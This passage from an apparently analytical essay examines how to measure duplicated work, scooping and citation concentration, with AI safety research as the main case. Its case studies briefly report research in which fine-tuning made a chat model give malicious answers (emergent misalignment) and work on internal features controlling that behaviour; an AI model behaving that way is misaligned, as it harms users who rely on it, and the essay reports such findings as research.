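Dividing 10,927 by the 29.3 million papers in PubMed gives a rate of about 0.04 percent, but that is not a usable estimate because most papers may never have met the conditions, and Clancy could not tell how many did. Machine learning would present an additional difficulty, because authors there often cite six or eight papers together to support a general remark, which shows little more than that the papers share a topic.

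Kim and colleagues used the whole citation network. Their program takes many walks through it, each starting from a paper and moving to one of its references, then to one of that paper's references, and so on. From these walks it learns two embeddings for each paper. The "past" embedding reflects the work the paper drew on, and the "future" embedding reflects the later work that drew on it. If two papers have similar future embeddings, later researchers have used them in much the same way.

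They tried this on 332,518 papers from the journals of the American Physical Society and kept the pairs of nearest neighbours that had appeared in the same year. This gave 18,417 pairs, involving about 11 percent of the papers. These pairs were only candidates, because every paper has a nearest neighbour whether or not anybody duplicated it. The researchers then set aside review articles and checked by hand the 80 papers with more than 300 citations.

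Of those 80 papers, 64 belonged to simultaneous discoveries as Kim and colleagues define them. But in 30 of the 64, the same authors had spread one finding over several publications. Only 34 were independent, or 43 percent of the papers checked. Counting every candidate as an independent duplicate would therefore have overstated the number more than twofold, even among highly cited physics papers, where the method has the most citations to learn from. The share among the rest of the 18,417 pairs is unknown. The check also counted a paper as independent only if it explicitly acknowledged its counterpart, so it would have missed teams that never noticed each other.

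Both methods are slow because they need citations to accumulate. A paper that nobody has cited never enters the walks, so if most redundant papers attract few citations, the method will tend to miss them. Garfield (2004), recalling the origins of the Science Citation Index, writes that one of its stated goals was to prevent or identify unwitting duplication, and that he often found examples through bibliographic coupling, which links papers that have references in common. Coupling works on the day a paper appears because the references are already there, though two papers can cite the same work and reach different results.

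The wording of papers can also be analyzed as soon as they are published. Clancy describes a study that used a program to find new technical terms in evolutionary medicine that stayed in use. Of 3,488 such terms introduced between 2007 and 2011, 197 (5.6 percent) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. That probably overstates independent discovery, because the count did not exclude authors who used their own new term in two papers.

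Text embeddings compare whole papers rather than single terms. Shu and Pan (2023), in *The survival of scientific stylization*, measured how far each of 58 million papers lay from the five most similar papers of the same field and year. The average distance fell from 0.613 in the 1960s to 0.427 in the 2010s. Growth alone could produce such a fall, because the nearest papers move closer as a field grows, even if researchers choose their subjects at random. The fall therefore does not by itself show that duplication has increased across science. In surgery, which Shu and Pan describe as expanding, the distance fell rapidly, from 0.570 to 0.350.

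### A procedure for safety papers

None of these methods would work without changes on AI safety research, where most papers are recent and many have few citations. A workable procedure would combine parts of them.

To count near-simultaneous papers, the analyst should first record the date of each paper's earliest public version, whether that was a preprint, a forum post or a company's web page, and then keep the pairs on the same idea that appeared within, say, six months of each other. A wide window includes teams that copied the first paper, while a very narrow one misses teams that had the same idea but took longer to write it up. No length is right for every kind of project, so the analyst should report results for several.

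The next step is to match papers by claim rather than topic. A person or a language model writes one sentence giving each paper's main claim, including what the researchers did, to which kind of system, and what happened. For the invented Lyon paper described earlier, the sentence might be "further training on harmless cooking questions makes a chat model refuse fewer dangerous requests". Comparing embeddings of these sentences can then produce a shortlist of papers with similar claims.

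This step removes pairs that share an author, because nearly half of the confirmed physics papers were in such pairs. It would also be sensible to flag pairs from the same laboratory or training programme, since two students of one mentor may have got the idea from the same conversation even if they share no co-author.

Two readers then separately classify each remaining pair as an independent duplicate, a replication, an extension or a mere resemblance. They check the related-work sections, any notes about concurrent work, and changes between preprint versions. An acknowledgement of the other work is useful evidence, but its wording matters. In one of the physics papers in the hand check, the authors mention that they had recently become aware of similar work by another group, which suggests independence, whereas a statement that they build on the other group's method would suggest the opposite.

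Finally, the analyst needs to know how many matches would occur by chance. One way is to mix the shortlisted pairs with random pairs from the same subfield and months, without telling the readers which are which. If the readers call many of the random pairs duplicates, their standard is too loose. The analyst can then estimate how many of the shortlisted matches are similar mistakes.

### Why matches grow faster than papers

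Large subfields can look more repetitive than small ones merely because they contain more pairs, and the same effect distorts comparisons between years. A collection of n papers contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If any two papers match with a fixed probability p, the expected number of matching pairs is

M = p · n(n − 1)/2

which grows roughly with the square of n. Let p be one in 10,000. A hundred papers form 4,950 pairs, so we would expect about half a match. A thousand papers form 499,500 pairs and should give about 50 matches. The field has grown tenfold and the number of matches a hundredfold. The share of papers with at least one match has risen from about 1 percent to about 9.5 percent.

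The tracker's three conferences had 101 safety papers in 2023, which form 5,050 possible pairs, and 744 in 2025, which form 276,396, about 55 times as many. A 55-fold rise in look-alike pairs would therefore not be evidence that researchers had become more inclined to copy each other or follow fashions.

The meaning of such an increase depends on whether the matches are real. If they are errors by the program or the readers, duplication appears to rise only because there are more pairs to misjudge. If they are true duplicates, more of the field's work is duplicated, even though nobody's habits have changed. A constant p then means that the supply of questions has not grown with the number of people, and μ in the Poisson model has risen.

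It therefore helps to report the match rate per pair, p, alongside the number of matches. If we assume for simplicity that two papers match whenever they address the same question, p is the Herfindahl index again, calculated over single questions instead of broad subfields. In the example with 1,000 ideas, an even spread gives p = 0.001, and the clustered spread gives about 0.003. A rising p would suggest that researchers are converging on fewer questions. If p fell in inverse proportion to the field's size, new questions would be opening up about as fast as new researchers arrived, and the typical paper would be no more likely to have a match than before.

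### Two clusters in safety research

Two well-known groups of safety papers illustrate how these steps would apply to real cases. Because these groups are well known, they can't show how common such cases are.

The first example comes from interpretability research in autumn 2023. Single neurons in a language model are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. One hypothesis was that the model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network designed to recover these combinations. It learns a large dictionary of them and is trained to reconstruct the model's internal activity at any moment from only a few entries.

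On September 15, Hoagy Cunningham and four colleagues posted *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. About three weeks later, Trenton Bricken and a large team at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*. Both papers reported that the dictionary entries were easier to interpret than the neurons. They share no authors, and the pair passes all three tests of date, claim and authorship.

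The two studies differ a good deal in their details. Cunningham's team studied small public models with several layers and had another language model score how interpretable the entries were. It also used the entries to trace how a model identifies the recipient in a sentence. Anthropic's team studied a model with a single layer, split 512 neurons into more than 4,000 entries, and had a person rate neurons and entries without knowing which were which. It also tested whether two separately trained models yielded similar entries.

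Anthropic's report cites the September preprint, whose first version came out too early to cite the report. Three weeks is too short for a project of that size, so the Anthropic team must have been well under way when the preprint appeared. It is less clear whether the two teams arrived at the method independently. Anthropic researchers had discussed the general approach in a 2022 paper on small artificial models. In December of that year Lee Sharkey, later one of Cunningham's co-authors, posted early results with sparse autoencoders on the Alignment Forum, and another co-author described features from a small language model there in July 2023. A search limited to preprints would find two teams publishing the same idea within three weeks. With the forum posts included, it looks more like several people had been developing the method in public for most of a year. Neither paper is redundant,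 since the central claim was hardly established in September and the second paper tested it in a different way.

The second cluster followed a surprising experiment. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a chat model to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment, and several groups set out to explain it. The experiment was what Whitty calls an unlocking idea, and the cluster appeared about four months later.

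In mid-June Anna Soligo and three colleagues posted *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. They trained an openly available model on bad medical advice and compared its average internal activity during misaligned and aligned answers. The difference was a single direction, a pattern of activity that can be stronger or weaker. Removing it made the model much less misaligned, and also reduced misalignment in versions of the model trained on other harmful data. Within two weeks a team at OpenAI published *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They applied sparse autoencoders to one of the company's models and found several relevant features, the strongest of which was associated with morally questionable characters in text. Strengthening that feature made misaligned answers more frequent, and weakening it made them less frequent.

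Again the two papers shared no author, and they appeared too close together for either team to have based its experiments on the other's paper. Their claims match when stated broadly, because both teams found that a simple internal pattern controls the behaviour. The narrower claims differ, because one paper is about a direction that carries over between differently trained versions of a model, and the other is about a feature that resembles a character the model has learned to imitate. At the end of July a third paper, *Persona Vectors*, described an automatic way of finding directions for traits such as malice and flattery, and used those directions to predict how training would change a model. It would belong to the cluster only under the broad wording.

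Historians have also had difficulty deciding what counts as the same discovery. Whitty quotes Thomas Kuhn's view that the famous simultaneous discovery of energy conservation was really the quick and untidy appearance of the pieces from which others soon assembled the theory, rather than one discovery. An analyst counting duplicates among safety papers has to decide how broadly to state each claim before looking at the pairs, and should publish the count under at least two wordings, because the choice of wording could determine whether a question looks crowded.

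## How often researchers are scooped and what it costs them

Counts of near-simultaneous papers miss the teams that gave up when a rival published, so measuring the scooping rate requires some record of unpublished work.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, describe two further difficulties. Researchers in many fields ask open-ended questions, so two projects on the same topic may not compete. For example, economists publish many studies of how minimum wages affect employment, but the studies use different methods and settings, so the first doesn't necessarily scoop the next. It also takes expertise to judge how similar two projects are, and nobody could do it by hand for thousands of pairs. Hill and Stein therefore chose structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules.

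### Races in the Protein Data Bank

Structural biologists upload the protein shapes they find to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive with more than 150,000 entries. Most journals require this before publication. The projects are easy to compare because 91 percent use the same technique, in which researchers crystallize the protein and infer its shape from how the crystals scatter x-rays. The archive groups proteins by how similar their chains of amino acids are. Hill and Stein treated two proteins as the same target if their chains were at least 50 percent similar, and found much the same results when they required 100 percent.

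The archive records when a team deposits a structure and when the structure becomes public, usually two to six months later. Until then, competitors can't find out that it exists. The archive releases the structure after a year even if no paper has appeared, so finished but unpublished projects also stay on record.

This hidden interval makes it possible to identify a race. Suppose one team deposits a structure in March and a rival's version becomes public in June. The first team finished before it could see the rival's structure, so it must have worked independently. If its own structure comes out in August, it has been scooped. If it had deposited in July, it could have used the rival's structure to finish its own.

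In one such race in 2013, teams at the University of California, Irvine and at Leiden University deposited structures of the same protein complex a week apart. The Leiden team had collected its x-ray data seven months before the Irvine team, but Irvine's structure came out in June and Leiden's in August. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while Leiden's appeared in a specialist journal and received 39.

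Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5 percent. They put a project's chance of losing a race at about 3 percent. The true figures are probably a little higher, because Hill and Stein left out pairs released less than two weeks apart and pairs that a journal had printed side by side.

Competition was heaviest on the structures that other scientists most wanted. Papers from racing projects received an average of 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others.

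### What losing costs

Hill and Stein estimated the harm of being scooped by comparing the losers of each race with the winners. Teams from top universities won slightly more often, so winning was not purely luck, but adjusting for such differences barely changed the results.

Winning teams published 88 percent of their projects, and being scooped lowered the chance of publication by 2.6 percentage points. Scooped projects were about 20 percent less likely to reach a top-ten journal and received 21 percent fewer citations. The scooped paper still got about 44 percent of the two papers' combined citations, far more than in models like Dasgupta and Maskin's, where nearly all the credit goes to whoever is first.

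Most of the citation penalty was explained by which journal published each paper. Among races where both papers reached a ranked journal, the loser received 16 percent fewer citations, but only 4 percent fewer once Hill and Stein adjusted for the journal. Losers whose structures came out within a month of the winner's had no citation penalty, while those about eight months behind received half as many citations. The penalty was largest for early-career scientists, whose other work received 34 percent fewer citations over the next five years.

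Hill and Stein also asked structural biologists to imagine having just finished a very promising project. The 822 respondents estimated the chance that somebody would scoop them between submission and publication, and then what would happen if a rival's paper appeared in *Science*. Because the scenario describes an unusually good project, the table also gives the archive's figures for similar cases, in which the loser was scooped soon after depositing and at least one team published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*.

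| | All projects in the archive | Similar projects in the archive | Biologists' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped | 3% | 8% | 27% |
| Chance of publishing after being scooped | 85% | 98% | 67% |
| Citation penalty | 21% | 14% | 59% |

In an earlier version of the study, Hill and Stein's 2023 working paper, the biologists' estimate of the chance of being scooped was 25 percent, based on 915 respondents. In both versions, the biologists much overestimated the risk. Part of the gap may come from how scooping is defined, because a biologist might feel scooped by a paper that explains what a protein does, which the archive would not record as a race. Only 9 percent of those invited to take the survey replied, and people who worry about scooping may have been more willing to answer.

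### Teams that lose before they finish

The 3 percent covers only teams that had already deposited a structure. Hill and Stein also looked for teams that had collected their x-ray data but not yet deposited when a rival's structure came out. Most deposits state when the data were collected, so Hill and Stein could identify these teams if they eventually deposited. Among the projects with enough information, 1,778 teams were scooped before depositing and 979 after. The 1,778 excludes teams that gave up after being scooped, so the real gap must be larger.

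Early losers could still change their plans, and many did. They took 1.4 years longer from data collection to release than teams scooped after depositing, though part of the difference arises because the archive's one-year limit restricts how long late losers can delay. They were more likely to add proteins to the paper, and their titles were less likely to contain "structure" and more likely to contain words such as "function" or "mechanism". They also more often used a known structure as a template for solving a similar one, which suggests they were learning from the winner.

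Published papers therefore show only part of the duplicated effort. In the invented example from earlier, suppose the Toronto team had seen Lyon's preprint halfway through its own experiments. It might have added a much larger model and cited Lyon as its starting point. The paper would then have looked like Nairobi's incremental extension, although Toronto had spent months duplicating Lyon's work. Neither comparing claims nor searching for similar wording would reveal that duplication. The months would not have been entirely wasted, though, because the experience would have helped Toronto carry out the extension.

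### Competition and quality

The risk of being scooped can also lower the quality of the paper that is published first. *Race to the Bottom*, a companion study by Hill and Stein (2025), models a scientist deciding how long to work on a project before publishing. More time improves the work but increases the risk that somebody else publishes first. Important projects attract more competitors, so the model predicts that scientists will rush the most important work.

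To test this, they used facts known before each project began, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how many citations the structure would receive. They called this prediction the structure's potential. Compared with structures near the bottom of the range, those near the top were 60 percent more likely to be in a race, took over two months less to complete, and scored 0.7 standard deviations lower on measures such as how sharply the x-ray data resolved the molecule.

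To check whether important proteins are simply harder to study, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose task is to map many kinds of protein and who publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. Quality also fell with potential in these groups, but less steeply. The difference between the two slopes suggests that competition accounts for about 0.4 of the 0.7 standard deviations. Later teams made up most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again, at an estimated cost of $1.5 to $8.8 billion since 1971. Some of the papers in this field that would be counted as duplicates therefore improve on rushed work.

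A survey experiment with 8,237 researchers tested whether the pattern extends beyond structural biology. Some imagined a project that almost certainly had a competitor, and others imagined one that almost certainly had none. In every field surveyed, from ecology to optics, those who imagined a competitor expected to finish sooner, and in nearly every field they also planned fewer quality checks. Structural biologists expected to take 11 months with a competitor and 17 without one. The survey did not include computer science.

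### Protecting scooped work

Some journals now offer scoop protection, meaning they will consider a paper even if another team recently published the same finding. *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, 2021) simulated the effect of such policies. Each simulated scientist has a habitual sample size. Larger samples make a study more reliable but take longer to collect, so the scientist is more likely to be scooped. Later generations tend to copy the sample sizes of the scientists who earned the most rewards.

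In the model, scientists drifted towards small, unreliable studies when being first was rewarded much more than being second. Increasing the reward for second place or making studies harder to start weakened this drift. Larger rewards for negative results made the problem worse. *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*, a blog post about the model, explains that small studies often miss real effects, so scientists could easily produce negative results and still collect the reward.

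The post also quotes a reviewer who said that none of the results were surprising given how the model was built. The objection is fair, because the simulation shows that the argument is consistent, not that real scientists behave this way. *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* provides some evidence from people. In this 2019 laboratory experiment, participants gathered less information when they had to compete to be first.

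Scoop protection also affects counts of duplicates. *Strength in numbers* (2020), an editorial in *Nature Communications*, commits the journal to ignoring competing work that appears while a paper is under review. If such policies lead more scooped teams to publish, the number of duplicate papers will rise even if no more teams are duplicating each other's work.

### What carries over to safety research

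The 5 percent figure comes from structural biology, a field with well-defined targets, secretive teams and a central archive. In Hill and Stein's survey, 80 percent of structural biologists said they rarely or never share findings before journal publication. AI safety researchers, by contrast, often post preprints as soon as they finish, and they have no common registry of projects.

Fast release changes the scooping rate even if competition stays the same. If rivals release the same result at a steady rate of λ per month, a project that stays private for T months has a probability of

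1 − e^(−λT)

of losing priority. A 3 percent risk over a four-month hidden interval corresponds to λ ≈ 0.0076. With the same competition, the risk would be about 0.4 percent for a finished paper that stays private for half a month, and about 17 percent for a project that stays private for two years from start to finish. A scooping rate therefore means little unless we know when the clock started. A low rate among finished safety papers could simply reflect how quickly authors post them.

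AI tools may shorten projects further, which lowers T in the formula, while helping more rivals reach the same result, which raises λ, so the net effect on scooping could go either way. Scientific American reported on two teams of cryptographers who reached overlapping results with help from AI. One researcher said that barely two weeks had passed since the idea first formed. Another was not surprised by the overlap, because everybody has access to ChatGPT.

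The penalty for being scooped may also be different in safety research. *Priority of discovery in the life sciences* (Vale and Hyman, 2016) splits priority into disclosure, when a discovery becomes public, and validation, when other scientists judge it. A preprint settles the date of disclosure without waiting for a journal. Since most of the citation penalty in structural biology came through journals, it might be smaller in safety research, where many people read a paper before any conference has accepted it. The sparse autoencoder preprints described earlier also appeared three weeks apart, within the one-month gap that carried no penalty in structural biology.

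Hill and Stein expect researchers to rush important projects only where researchers agree in advance which projects are important, lose something by coming second, and do better work when they take longer. The first condition probably held after the emergent misalignment result, when several groups looked for an explanation. It is less likely to hold for conceptual work, where researchers disagree about which questions matter.

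### Possible sources of data

Conference submissions are the closest equivalent to the Protein Data Bank's deposits. Everyone submits by the same deadline, and ICLR makes its submissions public, including those it rejects. If two submissions make the same claim and neither was public before the deadline, the teams probably worked independently. An analyst could also check whether authors withdrew a submission after a rival's preprint came out. But the analyst couldn't tell from a shared deadline which team finished first, and the data would still leave out teams that gave up before the deadline.

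Project lists from fellowship programmes could help identify some of those teams. MATS runs twelve-week cohorts, and some fellows stay on for another six to twelve months. It lists its fellows' finished papers with their dates. Comparing these with a list of the projects fellows planned at the start would show which projects never produced a paper. MATS would also have to record why each one stopped, since research projects can fail for reasons unrelated to a competitor. Fellows are mostly newcomers, so their experience may not represent the field.

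Acknowledgements of concurrent work are easier to collect but miss many cases. In the Protein Data Bank, only 33 percent of scooped papers cited the paper that beat them, and the share fell below 14 percent when the releases were less than a month apart. Safety researchers can revise a preprint after noticing a rival paper, which may raise the share. But they also have a reason to describe a slightly earlier paper as concurrent, because it makes their own look more original.

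An acknowledgement also doesn't prove that the teams were unaware of each other. In October 2025 two teams published papers on inoculation prompting, which means asking a model for an unwanted behaviour during training so that it is less likely to show that behaviour afterwards. Anthropic, writing about one of the papers, describes the other, *Inoculation Prompting* by Tan and colleagues (2025), as concurrent and credits that team with the name both papers use. The teams must have been in contact before publishing. The public version history of *Inoculation Prompting* begins on October 5, but it doesn't show when either team started work. Hill and Stein's rules would not count the pair as a scoop, because the papers came out together.

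Surveys could reach people who abandoned their projects, but the results would depend heavily on the questions. The structural biologists overestimated their risk at least threefold, so it would be better to ask researchers what happened to their last three projects than to ask for a forecast. Questions about whole careers are also hard to interpret. Hill and Stein cite a 1974 survey in which nearly two-thirds of scientists said they had been scooped at least once. A 3 percent risk per project could produce a similar figure, because a scientist who completes 30 projects at that risk has a 60 percent chance of being scooped at least once.

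Accounts by individual safety researchers are anecdotal, but they can describe cases that publication records would miss. In one online discussion, a newcomer to AI governance said they had dropped a project after the preparatory work because a similar paper had come out. A more experienced researcher, who was hiring at the time, replied that overlapping work released at the same time would not count much against an applicant, and that independent attempts at the same question often lead to better work overall. The newcomer answered that this was good advice for people who had something to release, but their project had not got that far.

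## How concentrated citations are

Few records exist of abandoned projects, but databases list billions of citations. If researchers in a crowded field keep building on the same few papers, citations in that field should be highly concentrated, and two simple measures can test for this.

### The Gini coefficient and top shares

Economists use the Gini coefficient to describe income inequality. For citations, it is 0 when every paper has the same number and close to 1 when one paper has them all. To calculate it, sort the n papers from the fewest citations (x₁) to the most (xₙ):

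G = 2 · (1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + n·xₙ) / (n · total citations) − (n + 1)/n

A top share is simply the percentage of all citations that go to the most-cited papers, usually the top 1 percent.

The table shows both measures for invented fields, each with ten papers and 100 citations. In field A, the sum in the brackets is 927, so G = 1,854/1,000 − 1.1 = 0.754. Because each field has so few papers, the most-cited paper stands in for the top 1 percent.

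| Field | Citations to each paper | Gini | Top paper's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 12, 70 | 0.75 | 70% |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 18, 37, 45 | 0.75 | 45% |
| A, without its uncited papers | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 12, 70 | 0.69 | 70% |

A and B have the same Gini coefficient, although one paper dominates A and three papers share all the citations in B. The share of citations going to the most-cited papers is therefore worth reporting as well. Leaving out uncited papers lowers the coefficient, and only some studies include them.

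### Large fields and their canon

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations from 1960 to 2014, in 241 scientific subjects. They expected citations to be more concentrated in fields that publish more papers each year, because readers and reviewers who can't absorb them all judge new work by its relation to papers they already know. Authors respond by presenting their work as a continuation of those well-known papers, which gain citations with each new publication. Ideas that don't fit are less likely to be published or read. When too many new ideas appear at once, they also compete with one another, and none may spread far enough to become established.

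The citations matched these predictions. Chu and Evans give detailed figures for electrical and electronic engineering:

| Papers published per year | Citations to the top 0.1% | Citations to the top 1% | Citations to the least-cited half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

The most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in large fields. Chu and Evans used a rank correlation to compare each subject's 50 most-cited papers in one year with those in the next. The correlation is 1 if the order stays the same and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The predicted correlation rose from 0.25 for a field with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 for one with 100,000. In the largest fields, the most-cited papers on average received as many citations each year as the year before, while papers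 just outside the top 1 percent received about 17 percent fewer.

Fields usually grow as they age, which makes the cause hard to identify. A young field might try several approaches, settle on a productive one and then attract more researchers because of it, in which case the canon would explain the growth. Chu and Evans admit that they can't rule this out directly. Their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* compares each subject with itself over time and adjusts for the calendar year. A tenfold increase in papers then raises the rank correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. Going from 1,000 papers to 100,000 is two tenfold increases, so size would account for 0.18 of the 0.49 difference, a little over a third.

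They also followed individual authors in electrical engineering. When the field was ten times larger, a citation by the same author was about two percentage points more likely to go to a top 1 percent paper. Field size does seem to increase the concentration of citations, but by less than the raw comparison suggests.

### How growth distorts the measures

The Gini coefficient can change even if researchers' citing habits don't. Kim, Adolph and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this by simulation in *The Influence of Changing Marginals on Measures of Inequality in Scholarly Citations*. They used the real numbers of papers and citations in four broad fields from 1996 to 2014, but a paper in the top 1 percent was always 64 times as likely to attract a given citation as one in the bottom 70 percent. The Gini coefficient still fell, much as it had in the real data. The Herfindahl index and the share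 of papers with at least one citation were also biased towards showing less inequality.

The bias arises because citations come in whole numbers. When there are few to go round, many papers have none, which looks like extreme inequality. As the total grows, less popular papers pick up their first citations. In an invented field of 1,000 papers, 100 popular papers are each nine times as likely to attract a citation as any of the others. They therefore receive half of all citations on average, however many there are. If citations arrive at random with these odds, the expected results are:

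| Total citations | Papers without any | Gini, all papers | Gini, cited papers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 84% | 0.87 | 0.18 |
| 2,000 | 30% | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| 20,000 | almost none | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Including uncited papers lowers the Gini coefficient. In the first row, most cited papers have exactly one citation, so they look nearly equal.

Some of the increase in Chu and Evans's Gini coefficients may have arisen in this way. The least-cited half of electrical engineering papers could hardly have received 43.7 percent of citations unless the count excluded uncited papers and most of the papers counted had a single citation. The later rise in the top shares is harder to explain this way. As the field grew from 50,000 to 100,000 papers a year, the top 1 percent's share of citations rose by almost five percentage points, while the bottom half's share barely changed. Kim, Adolph and colleagues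 also found little bias in a measure of the very top of the distribution, except in the humanities, where citations were scarce.

Their correction compares equal numbers of papers and citations from every year. The analyst chooses a base year, such as 1996, and randomly draws as many papers from each later year as there were in the base year. From the citations to those papers, the analyst then draws as many as the base year's papers received. The analyst calculates the Gini coefficient for this sample, repeats the draw several times and averages the results. When Kim, Adolph and colleagues did this, most of the apparent fall in inequality between 1996 and 2014 disappeared.

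Their finding of stable inequality doesn't necessarily contradict Chu and Evans. It is based only on citations that papers received within about two years of publication, so the old classics that Chu and Evans found at the top would not appear in the data.

Safety research has grown so fast that comparing years without correcting for growth would be nearly useless. The three-conference tracker's nine safety papers for 2019 are too few for a base year, but the 351 safety preprints counted for 2021 might be enough. An analyst could draw 351 preprints from each later year and count only the citations each preprint received in its first two years. The latest usable year would be 2024, because preprints from 2025 are still collecting citations in that window. The top 1 percent of each sample would be only three or four papers, so one highly cited paper could change the result.

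### Evidence from AI and safety research

Two recent studies measured citation concentration in neighbouring fields. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed 7.2 million computer science papers. The Gini coefficient of the citations made each year rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 after 2017, when the design behind today's language models appeared, and then fell slightly. The study included only papers cited in the year being measured and describes no correction for growth, so part of the increase could be the same artefact as in the last column of the table above.

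Ma, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?*, studied 60,406 papers from seven AI and language-processing conferences between 2014 and 2024. The Gini coefficients for citations were mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 and did not rise steadily. At most of the conferences, citations were spread most evenly around 2019 to 2021. Without resampling, the coefficient can't fully account for differences in conference size, though Ma and colleagues present it as a fair way to compare conferences of different sizes.

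Ma and colleagues also report that in eight of nine research areas, including one that combines interpretability with fairness, citations grew more slowly relative to papers in years with more papers. They interpret this as diminishing marginal returns. This is weak evidence for the crowding claim, because each correlation rests on about ten yearly values, and any two quantities that trend over time will be correlated, whether or not one causes the other.

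No published study appears to report a Gini coefficient or a top 1 percent share for safety research itself. The tracker lists citation networks as possible future work. ETO's *AI safety*, a page of statistics for 2019 to 2024, allows a rough calculation. It lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author, which average 48.1 citations each. Of these, 1,643 are "top-cited", meaning among the most-cited 10 percent of their year, and they average 235.3 citations. So 14 percent of the articles have about 68 percent of the citations. The Gini coefficient for these articles must therefore be at least 0.68 − 0.14 = 0.54, however citations are distributed within the two groups.

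Citations are therefore clearly spread unequally across safety articles in ETO's broad sense, as they are across AI conference papers, although older articles have had more time to collect them. ETO also reported an average of 28 citations per safety article and 16 per AI article in its data to 2023. A few highly cited papers alone could produce that difference.

### Communities that don't read each other

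Citation measures can miss duplication when two communities work separately on similar problems, as safety and ethics researchers may do. Roytburg and Miller analysed 4,564 authors with at least two safety or ethics papers at the conferences studied, and found that 83.1 percent of co-authorship links, meaning pairs of people who had written together, were within one community.

The 17 percent of links that cross between safety and ethics must involve authors with a mixed record, because someone with only pure safety papers cannot share a paper with someone who has only pure ethics papers. Roytburg and Miller's description of these links as joining authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics therefore can't be quite right. About half of the 4,564 authors had a mixed record, and they apparently assigned each of these authors to one side.

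The method also creates some of the separation, because a paper's keywords help determine the labels of everyone who wrote it. Links between papers avoid this problem, and they show a divide that is real but far from complete. Of the pairs of papers that shared an author, 71.2 percent were on the same side, compared with about half if authors moved between the sides at random. Another test in the study found that chains of at most five co-authorship links connected 23.6 percent of pairs of safety authors and 16.9 percent of pairs with one author from each side, but only 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics authors.

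The divide between ethics and safety research could still hide duplicated work. Roytburg and Miller note that transparency research in ethics and interpretability research in safety both try to make opaque models understandable. Suppose an ethics team and a safety team invent the same way of tracing a model's decision back to its training data. Each team uses its own field's vocabulary and submits to its own field's conferences, where the reviewers know the same literature as the team. A keyword search would probably not find the other team's paper. Later researchers follow the references in the papers they read, so the two lines of work could continue for years without citing each other.

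Programs that look for papers cited together would miss this pair. The duplication would also lower the top papers' share of citations, making the field look less concentrated. If the two sides were equally large and each paper received 20 percent of the citations on its own side, each would have only 10 percent of the combined total.

Separating citations by where they come from would help. *Whose fairness?* (2026) compares citations from within a collection of 692 papers on AI bias with citations from all fields. The research areas ranked in nearly the same order on both counts, but that doesn't show which individual papers outsiders read. For safety and ethics, an analyst could count how often each field cites the other, then read the pairs of papers that make similar claims without citing each other.

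Within safety research, *What holds AI safety together?* appears to show much closer contact. The 200 papers it examines have 1,815 authors from 363 institutions, and chains of co-authorship connect more than 95 percent of the authors. This is unsurprising in a hand-picked canon, because prominent researchers are especially likely to have written with several groups. The papers also have at least nine authors on average, and one shared author is enough to connect two teams. Even so, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which contributed the most papers, were less central to the network than leading universities, which suggests that the companies collaborate less with others.

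A collection of famous papers can't be used to measure citation concentration, because it leaves out most rarely cited work. One commenter suspected that adding papers from fellowship programmes would bring in 400 to 500 papers, many of them not among the original 200. The compilers agreed that a larger, less selective collection would be an important check. They considered analysing citations but found no convincing way to adjust for a paper's age, and noted that a citation can express approval or criticism.

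### Herding, foundations and benchmarks

High citation concentration supports the crowding claim only if it comes from herding, in which researchers choose a question because a famous paper made it fashionable. They would then cite that paper and compete to answer the same few follow-up questions.

Researchers may also cite the same paper because it provides a sound foundation. Chu and Evans report that a 1976 article describing a way to measure the amount of protein in a sample was the most cited in molecular biology every year from 1982. They concede that the field was hardly stagnant over that time. Thousands of biologists used the method to answer different questions.

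A shared benchmark (a standard test or data set) has a similar effect. If every team that develops a safeguard tests it on the same list of dangerous requests, they will all cite the paper that introduced the list, and readers can compare their results. Citations to such resources are normally concentrated. *LAND* (2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.65 in 2025 for citations to neuromorphic data sets, which researchers use to develop computing systems modelled on the brain. Until 2015 the coefficient was zero, even though one data set received every citation, because it was the only public data set of this kind.

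To tell these cases apart, an analyst would have to look at why later papers cite the famous one. Papers that cite the experiment that revealed emergent misalignment, for example, may mention it as one instance of a safety problem, use its training data, or offer a new explanation of the effect. Only the papers offering explanations compete to answer the same question, and the analyst would still have to check whether those explanations repeat each other.

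Even a shared foundation can harm a field in the long term. Lu and colleagues consider the objection that convergence is normal and efficient in science, and reply that a field also needs enough variety to produce the successor to its current approach. Their argument supports funding neglected approaches whether or not the papers on the dominant approach are redundant.

Rarely cited papers are just as hard to interpret. If Chu and Evans are right that readers are overloaded, some of these papers contain valuable ideas that nobody had time to notice. An additional paper could then contribute something new and still leave the field worse off by drawing attention away from a better one.

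## Novelty scores computed from citations

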